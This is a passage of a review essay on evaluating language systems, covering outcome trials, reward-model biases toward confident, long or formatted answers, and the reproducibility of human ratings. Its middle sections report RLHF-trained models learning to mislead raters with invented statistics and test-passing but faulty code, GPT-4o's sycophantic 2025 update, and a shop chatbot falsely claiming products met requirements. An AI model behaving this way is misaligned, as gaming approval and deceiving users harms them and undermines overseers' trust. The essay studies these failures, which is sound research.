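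The search left out medical journals, which do publish trials of language software. Companies also run tests they never publish. Reiter reports that several people from industry told him their results were confidential, and he adds that companies are reluctant to publish negative findings about their own products. The published record is therefore probably too small and too favourable.

### When is a trial worth the cost?

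In *Extrinsic versus intrinsic evaluation of natural language generation for spoken dialogue systems*, Hastie, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues suggest that researchers seldom run extrinsic evaluations because they cost so much to set up and run for a single component. The cost depends heavily on which outcome is measured. An online shop can count purchases automatically, as in a test by Russell and Gillespie that randomly assigned 88,106 visitors to one of two translation systems for customer reviews. The system built for the shop increased the share of visitors who bought something by 8.7%. A trial of health advice, by contrast, may have to follow people for months and check what they report.

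This creates a bias towards outcomes that are easy to record. Impact evaluation is safe from Goodhart's law only if the organisation has chosen the right outcome. Reiter argues that the law is no problem because impact evaluation directly measures the outcomes people care about, but a support team could reduce its handling time by sending careless replies, and a shop could sell more by translating reviews too favourably. Even STOP's main measure, not having smoked for a week, was a proxy for giving up permanently. Lennox and colleagues estimate that their success rate would have been 20% or more if they had trusted people's own reports, dropped everyone who didn't respond and counted only lighter smokers who already meant to quit.

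Trial results are also tied to the program and the people tested. The STOP trial tested one program on smokers in Aberdeen, and a developer who changed the letters would have needed another trial to know whether the new version worked. By the time a 20-month trial of a language model ended, its developer would probably have replaced the model several times. Ratings are far more practical for choosing among dozens of versions during development.

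For some purposes, ratings or simple checks are better than a trial. If a company wants to know whether readers find a letter rude, it should ask them. The STOP team compared methods of filling four pages without running over, which required no smokers. They also asked people to compare pairs of letters, and the results suggested that older readers preferred a more formal style. These studies were much cheaper than the trial and often easier to interpret, though some were too small to prove anything.

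A trial is the right tool when somebody is about to rely on a claim that a system changes what people do or what happens to them. For example, a hospital considering software to summarise consultations needs to know whether it saves doctors time without adding errors. Moramarco and colleagues first had clinicians correct computer-written summaries of mock consultations with actors. Moramarco later studied 20 clinicians using one system with real patients over seven months. Correcting its summaries took 9% less time than writing summaries from scratch, and the corrected summaries had slightly fewer mistakes. Reiter doubts that a 9% saving would justify the cost of the system, and ratings of the summaries could not have supported that judgment.

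Trials can also establish when ratings are good enough. Researchers would need ratings and outcomes for a dozen or more versions of a system to check whether the versions people rated higher also helped them more. Belz and Gatt made this comparison with automatic scores instead of ratings, but STOP had only two letters to compare, and the neonatal and customer-support studies had no more than three formats or periods each.

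## Do reward models favour answers that look good over answers that work?

People who label preference pairs usually have a few minutes to compare two answers. They don't have to run the code, take the medicine or buy the television. If they can't spot a mistake in that time, they go by what they can see, such as how long, tidy and confident an answer is. A reward model trained on their choices learns whatever predicts those choices, including these features.

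Suppose raters compare a correct but hedged answer with a wrong but confident one. If they spot the error in 20% of such pairs and otherwise pick the confident answer 70% of the time, the wrong answer wins 56% of the comparisons (0.8 × 0.7). Bradley–Terry training then gives the wrong answer a score about 0.24 higher. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of that gap more precise. For the correct answer to win most comparisons, raters would have to spot the error in about 29% of the pairs.

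### Errors that raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5, and another group mark whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Getting a fact wrong or misreporting something in the request lowered it much less.

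The error marks were also flawed. When the researchers slipped in answers to a different prompt, crowdworkers marked them as less factual, although an answer to the wrong question can still be true. A bad first impression apparently affected how they judged the facts.

In another experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either authoritatively or cautiously. Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a sample of these texts themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers' marks. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive texts. They also thought the cautious texts had more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with rated quality, though this may be partly because good answers sound more confident. The researchers acknowledge that their own marks aren't strictly unbiased, because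 they also designed the experiment.

### A penalty for admitting doubt

An early test of a reward model, in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), found a similar bias, though it was more against hedging than in favour of emphasis. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Human raters also marked down hedged texts but did not favour emphatic ones.

Newer reward models still favour answers that sound confident. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one that led RewardBench 2 at the time. They compared answers that began "The answer is" with the same answers after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated plainly. When the right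 answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

Hedges can help readers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to exactly the conversation turns where the AI was wrong. People then accepted 34% of the wrong turns instead of 59%, and their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. But when the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, about three in ten hedges landed on correct turns, and the benefit was no longer statistically significant.

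A hedge helps only if it tends to accompany errors, and language models are poor at hedging when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the tested models' wrong answers contained no hedge. If a reward model penalises every hedge, training on it won't teach a policy to hedge in the right places.

### Same facts, different style

Length and formatting are harder to study, because longer answers often contain more information. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) separated style from correctness by writing each right and wrong answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. A reward model has to pick the right answer in all nine pairings of the right answer's style with the wrong answer's style.

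| Right answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. For general questions, the researchers had it insert factual errors, and people checked the results. For maths and code, they sampled it repeatedly until they had a right and a wrong solution.

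In one example, an open reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong, but it still scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

The table shows accuracy for two reward models tested in the original paper and three tested in 2025 by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who developed the Skywork-Reward-V2 models.

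| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The model in the top row had the best average in 2024, but its accuracy on the hard pairs was slightly below chance. On hard pairs in maths and code, it picked the right answer only 28% and 31% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, an accuracy of 74.7% corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1 between the right and wrong answers, and its 46.6% on the hard pairs corresponds to a gap of about −0.1. As a rough estimate, style added 1.2 points to the score of a more elaborate wrong answer, slightly more than the 1.1 points that correctness added to the right answer.

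The bottom row shows that developers can nearly remove this bias. Liu, Zeng and colleagues credit their training data, 26 million preference pairs filtered with help from people and language models. For this model they also added pairs they had initially discarded, with the labels reversed. They tracked their scores on RM-Bench and five other benchmarks during development, so 93.5% may be slightly too high.

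Other reward models have improved less. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five open ones, which averaged 52.5% on the hard pairs. Four of the five date from 2024, so this average is weak evidence about the best current models. The fifth, a small Skywork-Reward-V2 model, is more informative. It scored 60.0% on RM-Bench's hard pairs but only 22.9% on a set of style-conflict pairs taken from chatbot users' votes, so a model can do passably on one test of style bias and badly on another.

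Liu, Yao and colleagues tested whether a better RM-Bench score leads to a better policy. They compared four reward models with the policies trained on them and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07), against 0.21 for the first RewardBench. They call the correlation strong, which is too generous for four reward models. They also used hard accuracy to predict results in maths and safety but normal accuracy for code, because code answers tend to share one style. Even with a reason, such choices make it easier to find a correlation.

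### Correcting one bias at a time

Attempts to remove length bias can go too far. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school maths questions, pairing a wrong answer with either a short right answer or a padded version of the same right answer. An older reward model picked the right answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, picked the right answer less often when it was padded.

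Reward models also still tend to favour answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The RewardBench 2 leader did so 31% of the time.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases without retraining. To reduce the penalty for hedging, for example, they averaged the reward model's internal states over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed the component along that direction from each new answer's internal state before the last layer computed the score. This worked fairly well for hedging and length. It failed for agreement with the user, because it also made the reward models less likely to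 favour answers that agreed with users who were right.

Even a successful correction may change little. When Fein and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to maths questions, removing the length component raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Liu, Miao and colleagues edited several features at once and raised their five models' average on RM-Bench's hard pairs to 60.8%. A language model judged that policies trained with one of the edited models gave less padded and less flattering answers of similar quality.

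*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that when developers suppress one bias, such as length, a policy may exploit another, such as flattery or a confident tone. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other sources of bias, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

A biased reward model would do less harm if people could see that the policy's answers had got worse, as they could when training on ROUGE produced unreadable summaries. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether people notice such a decline.

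In one task, a language model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Both tasks have known right answers, but the researchers trained the models to score higher on a stand-in for human approval. For the questions, they used a reward model trained either on people's judgments of similar arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests available, because people checking programs had written only two or three simple tests each.

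The team then paid people to judge 250 answers per task from before and after training, with a bonus for correct judgements. Readers had three minutes per question, while programming students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
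| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after training, but the answers were hardly any more correct. In the top row, readers were wrong more than half the time. They used their full three minutes on answers from both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. The trained models backed wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the students' own tests but failed others.

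Wen, Zhong and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Those models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem comes from rewards that imitate human approval, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The time limit kept readers from checking an argument against the whole text, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. This is a fair approximation of hurried labelling, but careful users would catch more errors. The models are also now old and had only seven billion parameters. Stronger models make fewer errors, though those errors may be harder to find.

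### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

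Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made this worse because it can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's automatic tests had looked good before the release, and so had a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but they were more concerned about tone and did not specifically report sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process did not test for. OpenAI followed the users' positive signals despite the testers' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

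OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the same period, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post gives figures, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The user trial was a weak safeguard in any case, because OpenAI's user trials rely partly on thumbs ratings, the same signal it had just added to training. Machine-translation researchers had the same problem when they used COMET both to choose translations and to grade them.

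*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training chat models already in public use, explains how thumbs ratings can mislead. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the useful clarifying question that came before it. They also tended to give one at the end of a conversation, while saying thanks and goodbye. A reward model trained on these ratings therefore favoured wordy answers and flattery. The developers stopped using such models as direct rewards and kept them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses.

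### A trial of what users achieve

The STOP trial and other outcome studies in NLG suggest a more direct test of reward models. A developer would train two policies from the same starting model, with the same prompts and settings but different reward models. The developer would then randomly assign users to the policies and record whether they achieved their goal, for example whether their program now runs or the tax office accepted their form.

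The sample-size formula from the smoking trial applies here too. To have an 80% chance of telling a success rate of 65% from one of 60%, the trial needs about

7.85 × [0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40] / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

users for each policy. A difference of ten points would need only about 350 per policy, and a difference of two points about 9,300. Even the largest of these numbers is small for a service like ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users in April 2025.

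The calculation assumes one task per user. If each person attempts m tasks, and the results of two tasks by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the number of tasks must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five tasks each and a correlation of 0.2, the trial needs about 2,640 tasks per policy, or about 530 people.

The formula also leaves out the need for several training runs per reward model. Two runs with the same reward model can produce different policies, so a trial with one policy per reward model can't show that the reward model made the difference. Asking users to rate the answers would also be worthwhile, to find out whether they did better with the policy they liked more.

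Meta has run an experiment close to this design. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would mark a response with a heart. They trained three policies that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, and randomly assigned users to them. Each policy answered at least a million prompts.

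| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and both policies trained for hearts learned to say goodbye. The policy with the heaviest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every turn. Both policies also ended their responses with about half as many follow-up questions.

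This trial measured approval, so it can't show whether people got more done. Hearts were also rare, so a 28% increase means about 1,280 per million responses instead of 1,000. The significance test treated every prompt as independent, but the researchers had randomised users, who may have sent many prompts each. The 28% result would probably remain significant after correcting for this, but the 9.7% result (p = 0.034) might not.

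Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured outcomes in a simulated shop where a chatbot advises customers who can't see the products' details. A purchase that fails the customer's requirement scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scores 0.8.

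Liang and colleagues first trained the chatbot on ratings that a language model playing the customer gave straight after the conversation. Satisfaction rose, but the purchase score fell below zero. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the trained chatbot said that two of the three on offer had it, when none did. The researchers then let the simulated customer learn how the purchase had turned out before giving a rating. Training on these ratings raised both satisfaction and the purchase score, and the chatbot said that no television met the requirement.

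The paper reports that real people in an online study also made better choices with the chatbot trained this way and were more satisfied with it. This is useful evidence that the timing of a rating matters. But the method is designed to avoid exposing people to real consequences, so it doesn't replace a trial with customers who spend their own money. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned users to policies trained with different reward models and compared what those users achieved in real use.

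### Cheaper tests

Until somebody runs one, developers can test reward models on questions whose answers they can check, as part of the PPE benchmark does. JudgeBench also does this, using pairs of answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model chose the correct answer in 83.4% of the pairs, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4o and 86.2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, at its "high" setting. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also had their reward models choose from growing numbers of candidate answers on five PPE tasks. The two best models' choices kept getting more accurate as the number grew, which would be unlikely if the models mostly measured style.

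These tests avoid hurried raters, but they also leave out the user. In the study of health questions by Bean and colleagues, users' confused descriptions were a problem. A test of finished answers can't detect that a policy has stopped asking for missing information, as the policies trained for hearts partly did. Many requests also have no answer that can be checked.

### When being liked is the aim

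Preference is the right target for some requests, and for a chatbot's tone. Someone who asks for a limerick and enjoys it has got what they wanted, and no later outcome could prove them wrong. Meta's largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and for role-play at least, a heart may be a reasonable measure of success. Style can matter in factual answers too, since headings make a long set of instructions easier to follow. RM-Bench allows a reward model to value style, as long as it doesn't prefer a wrong answer because of its formatting.

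It still matters whose preference the developer measures, and when. A paid rater's taste in poems may differ from the user's, and OpenAI concedes that one default personality can't suit everyone. A person can also enjoy a flattering conversation and later wish the chatbot had disagreed. For relationship advice, asking the user again after a month would be a better test than a heart reaction.

Most requests mix taste with fact. A wedding speech should be funny and get the couple's names right. If a developer adds a score for charm to a score for accuracy, enough charm can make up for a wrong name. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a response also has a high helpfulness score, but they leave this for future work.

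## Can human evaluations of text be repeated?

When researchers check metrics and LLM judges against people's ratings, they assume that a second group of people, asked the same questions about the same texts, would give similar answers. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, separate two parts of this assumption. An experiment is repeatable if other researchers can run it again with the same design. Its result is reproducible if the second run gives similar scores or leads to the same conclusions. If the original researchers have lost the instructions they gave their raters, nobody can repeat the experiment to find out whether its result is reproducible.

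Researchers more often report how well the raters within one experiment agreed. This is weaker evidence that an evaluation can be repeated, because five colleagues from one laboratory may agree with each other but disagree with raters from elsewhere.

### Fifteen meanings of "fluency"

To repeat an evaluation, a researcher has to know what the raters were judging. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, screened all 578 papers from the main natural language generation conferences between 2000 and 2019 and found 165 that reported a human evaluation. These papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single quality such as readability. For 279 of them, the paper didn't define the quality, and for 311 it didn't give the question that raters answered.

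The papers used 204 names for what Howcroft and colleagues considered 71 different qualities. A single name could also have several meanings. "Fluency" had 15, including grammaticality, readability, how human a text sounded, and combinations of these. Two studies could therefore report opposite results for the fluency of the same system without either being wrong.

Fifty of the questions asked about several qualities at once, for example how grammatical and readable a text was. A grammatical text that is hard to follow might get a 5 from one rater and a 2 from another, depending on which quality each rater gave more weight.

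The figures of 71 and 15 are rough, because Howcroft and colleagues had trouble agreeing on them. When nine of them independently labelled the qualities in ten papers, their agreement was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The five who agreed best reached only 0.25. The team revised its guidelines again after this test and attributed part of the disagreement to how little the papers explained.

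Reporting doesn't seem to have improved much since. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) covers papers from 2023 to 2025, including 356 that the researchers annotated by hand, and finds that under-reporting of important details is still widespread.

### Writing to the authors of 116 papers

The ReproHum project was set up to find out what makes a human evaluation reproducible. Starting with papers from a leading conference and a leading journal in language processing, its organisers planned to choose a balanced set of published experiments and have partner laboratories repeat each one. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) describe how this plan failed in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*.

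| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Published 2018–2022 and containing "human evaluation" and "participants" | 177 |
| Reported a new human evaluation that the project could afford and that needed no specialists such as doctors | 116 |
| An author replied to the project's emails | 45 |
| The author supplied enough information to start a detailed description | 20 |
| Every detail that the project needed was clear | 15 |

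Of the 116 papers, 15 (13%) passed the screening. The missing details were often basic. The number of raters was unclear in 59 papers, and the type of rater was unclear in 37. Authors who replied but couldn't help had often run the experiment as students. They had usually changed jobs since then, and nobody had kept the files. Some researchers at companies couldn't share their files for business reasons.

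The companion paper estimates that other researchers could repeat about 5% of human evaluations using only public information, and about 20% with the authors' help. Belz and colleagues checked the lower figure on a random sample of 20 papers, and found both the texts shown to raters and the form raters filled in for only one. That result is compatible with a true share of up to about 25%, but they had also found fewer than 5% in the original batch of 116. The 20% estimate is generous, since it is rounded up from 17% and includes five papers with some details still missing.

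Almost all of the 28 experiments in the 20 papers that reached the detailed stage collected opinions. Only two measured what people could do with a text, so the project provides little evidence on whether extrinsic evaluations are reproducible.

### Flaws in all six chosen experiments

The team chose six experiments to repeat and soon found flaws in five of them. A partner laboratory then found that the sixth was flawed too (Reiter, 2023, *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws*). *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) describes the problems without naming the papers.

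Some of the problems were programming errors. One program counted the factual mistakes that a rater had marked, but it stored only the last mistake in each sentence. If a sentence about a basketball game gave both the wrong score and the wrong day, the program counted one mistake instead of two. Another script presented one system's texts twice and left out a different system. Its authors said they introduced this error after the experiment, while documenting their code. If so, it didn't affect their result, but anyone who repeated the experiment with the public code would have run a different one.

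Other researchers had discarded ratings without a sound rule. One team kept only the ratings of the participant they considered most experienced. In a seventh experiment, which the project had not selected, researchers dropped every rating that was too far from the median. Thomson and colleagues give the example of four people who rate a sentence's fluency as 1, 1, 2 and 0 on a scale from 0 to 2. The median is 1 and the average distance from it is 0.5, so the rule discards the 2 and the 0. The two remaining ratings agree perfectly, although the original four covered the whole scale.

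One rating form was easy to fill in incorrectly. Raters had to count the sentences in a text and type a score for each, separated by commas. Some typed two scores for a text with three sentences.

Some of these flaws matter more than others. One team had published crowdworkers' identity numbers, which breached their privacy but didn't change the result. So although all six experiments had flaws, their conclusions aren't necessarily all wrong. But these experiments came from authors who had kept their records and were willing to share them, and there is no reason to think that the rest of the field is more careful. Thomson and colleagues cite a medical journal where an editor found flaws in 44% of submitted trials when he could see individual patients' data, compared with 2% when he couldn't.

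Almost no such errors appear in published corrections. The journal in the ReproHum sample told Reiter that it had issued only one correction to experimental results from 2013 to 2022.

Most of the remedies take little effort. Researchers can run a small pilot, have a colleague check the code, and decide before the experiment which ratings they will exclude. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) provides a standard datasheet for recording the details other researchers would need to repeat the evaluation.

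Repeating a faulty experiment exactly would be pointless, but a corrected version would no longer be the same experiment. The ReproHum team therefore decided to correct and standardise a larger set of experiments, have two laboratories run each one, and compare the two new runs. This tests whether a corrected experiment gives stable results, which is an easier test than whether published results can be reproduced.

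### Measuring how close two results are

The project's main measure of closeness is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the results divided by their mean. A standard deviation calculated from two or three results tends to be too small, so the project uses a version with a correction, written CV*. For n runs with mean m and sample standard deviation s,

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s / (c × m),

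where c is about 0.798 for two runs and 0.886 for three. A CV* of 0 means that the runs gave identical scores.

For example, raters in one experiment judged the readability of questions and answers about children's stories on a scale from 1 to 5. One system averaged 4.71 originally and 3.85 in the repeat. Shifting the scale to start at zero makes the scores 3.71 and 2.85. Their mean is 3.28, and their standard deviation is 0.86/√2, or 0.61. Dividing the standard deviation by 0.798 gives 0.76, multiplying by 1.125 gives 0.86, and dividing by the mean gives 0.26, so CV* is about 26.

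In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) classify reproducibility as good for a CV* up to about 10, medium from 10 to about 30, and poor above that. By this standard, the readability score has medium reproducibility.

One weakness of CV* is that it depends on the direction of the scale. If the same raters had scored how *un*readable the texts were, with 0 as the best score, the two averages would be 0.29 and 1.15. The gap would still be 0.86, but the mean would fall to 0.72 and CV* would rise to 119, even though the raters' opinions were the same. It is therefore safest to compare CV* between experiments whose average scores are in similar parts of their scales.

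CV* also ignores the order of the systems, which is usually what researchers want to know, so the project also reports the share of system pairs that both runs put in the same order.

### What the repeat experiments found

The early results were discouraging. Belz and colleagues reviewed the repeat studies from three shared tasks held between 2020 and 2022. No repeat study ranked the systems in the same order as the original on every quality it measured, though the rankings did match on three individual qualities. The best CV* was 6, for a simple task in which people said which of two positions a text took.

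ReproNLP, the later series of shared tasks, has collected repeats of the ReproHum experiments. The 2025 round added eight repeats of six experiments.

| What raters judged | Raters in the original and each repeat | Average CV* | System pairs in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7, 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Which of two rewritten texts was closer in meaning to the input | Unknown, 120, 120 | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
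| Readability of questions and answers | 5, 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a sentence kept its meaning in a new style | 6, 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4, 4, 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Whether a scientific definition contained an error | 2, 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

The readability raters in the repeat were stricter with every system but ranked the systems in the same order. By contrast, the experiment on overall quality compared two summarisers, and their ranking was reversed in the repeat whose scores were closer to the original's.

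The 2023 to 2025 rounds together gave results for 26 measured qualities. CV* was below 10 for eight of them, between 10 and 30 for 13, and above 30 for five. These results are much better than one might expect from the 5% estimate. Missing information makes most human evaluations hard to repeat, but the ones that researchers did repeat often gave fairly similar scores. The repeated experiments aren't typical, though, because the original researchers cooperated and the project had checked the designs.

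Belz and colleagues looked for features associated with better reproducibility, measured by CV* (lower is better). Nearly all experiments with seven or more raters had a CV* below 23. Experiments that asked raters to compare texts had an average CV* of 16, against 23 for those that asked raters to score each text separately. The two most reproducible experiments in the 2025 round both used comparisons.

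These patterns come from 26 results, many from the same few papers, rather than from controlled tests. One experiment with only three raters still had CV* values between 3 and 10 on three qualities. The two worst results, 85 and 150, came from asking people to count contradicted facts and redundancies. The people who counted contradicted facts also counted supported facts, with a CV* of 12, so counting may not be unreliable in general. If contradicted facts were rarer, as one would expect, their smaller average may explain much of the difference.

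### Untrained raters and borrowed answers

Ratings can also be unstable because raters can't see the differences that researchers are asking about. In 2021, Clark and colleagues showed people stories, news articles and recipes, and asked whether a human or a language model had written each one. Without training, people did no better than chance on text from GPT-3, then a leading model. The researchers tried three quick kinds of training, but accuracy rose to 55% at most, and the improvement wasn't significant across the three types of text. In explaining their choices, people often took the same feature as a sign of opposite things, a human author for one person and a machine for another.

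Such raters may still be able to judge quality, since someone with no idea who wrote a recipe might notice that it never uses the eggs. But their results suggest that a few minutes with an unfamiliar text aren't enough for subtle judgments. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, found that surface features often no longer distinguished the best systems' text. Professional translators who mark individual errors, as in the WMT contest, have a better chance of finding real differences.

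Researchers who hire crowdworkers can't be sure that people are making the judgments. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid crowdworkers to summarise research abstracts, recorded their keystrokes and ran the summaries through a detector of machine-written text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a later experiment, their estimate was about 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to use one, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half.

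Both experiments involved writing, and a worker who only has to click on a number has less reason to consult a chatbot. The temptation is greater when workers have to compare two long answers or explain a rating. Chatbots could make an evaluation look more reproducible, because workers in both runs might be submitting ratings from the same model. A researcher who used those ratings to validate an LLM judge would partly be measuring how well one language model agrees with another.

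### When raters have a right to disagree

A reproduction can fail even when nobody made a mistake. *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) studies how researchers' views of reproducibility have changed. It points out that identical experiments can give different results because they sampled different raters or texts, as well as because of poor practice.

Suppose 60% of all readers prefer system A to system B, and each has a firm opinion. A majority of five randomly chosen raters will then prefer A 68% of the time. Two faultless experiments with five raters each will therefore produce the same winner only 57% of the time (0.683² + 0.317²), compared with 50% by chance. With 101 raters each, they would agree about 96% of the time. Having the five raters read more texts wouldn't fix this, because the sample would still contain only five people.

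This defense of the second experiment also weakens the first. If five raters can't reveal what readers in general prefer, the original researchers had no basis for saying that A was better. They could have reported that three of their five raters preferred A, which would have been true whatever a later group thought.

The defence is also stronger for some questions than for others. Readers can reasonably differ over the overall quality of a summary, or over how strict to be about readability. The defence is weaker for the experiment on scientific definitions, where raters could look up the facts online. In the original, both raters found an error in 16% of one system's definitions, compared with 57% in the repeat. Different ideas of what counts as an error may explain some of that gap, but some raters must have missed real errors or marked correct statements as wrong. Strictness can't explain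 the result for restyled sentences either, where one system came first in the original, with 90 out of 100 for keeping the meaning, and last in the repeat, with 46.

Researchers could separate disagreement from carelessness by asking the same people the same questions again a few weeks later. If individuals repeat their answers while the groups differ, the disagreement is real, but if individuals contradict themselves, much of the difference is noise.

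The organisers of the 2025 round had language models do the rating tasks on which human runs had conflicted. On the definitions, the models ranked the systems in the same order as the original raters. On overall quality, their ratings agreed with the original run and one of the two repeats, and on restyled sentences their ratings were inconclusive. Belz and colleagues stress that a group of raters whose results differ from the models' may be unusual rather than careless. The check is also circular, because researchers trust language models as judges only to the extent that the models' ratings agree with people's. Repeating the experiment with more people would provide better evidence.

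### What unstable ratings do to a metric's record

Noise in human ratings makes metrics look worse than they are. Suppose two runs of a human evaluation correlate at only r because each contains independent random error of the same size. Then even a metric that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with either run at only about √r. The two runs on restyled sentences correlated at 0.32, which would limit a perfect metric to about 0.57, a low correlation on the scale Reiter used for BLEU. The 0.32 is very uncertain because it is based on only six systems.

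Some of the low correlations in Reiter's review may therefore reflect unstable ratings as well as flaws in BLEU. But unstable ratings can't fully explain BLEU's poor record, since Mathur and colleagues found other metrics that made fewer errors against the same human judgments.

Errors that raters share, such as overlooking factual mistakes in confident prose, can make a metric look better than it is. Repeating the experiment wouldn't expose these errors, because the new raters would probably miss the same mistakes.

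## How sound are the human judgments behind reward models?

Labels for reward models come from four sources. Companies pay people to compare responses, users vote on public sites such as Chatbot Arena, language models compare responses, and programs check answers that can be verified. One training set can draw on several of these. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 60,000 pairs. For 12,000 of them, people had also written their reasons. The other 48,000 had only labels and came from a mixture of older collections, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

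Dataset builders have changed their minds about whether to trust people or GPT-4 to judge responses. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the early datasets HH-RLHF and Open Assistant relied on crowdworkers or volunteers with limited quality control. UltraFeedback and Nectar then used GPT-4 instead of people. GPT-4 scored only 86.0% on RewardBench and tends to prefer its own responses. Some later builders went back to paying people, with stricter checks.

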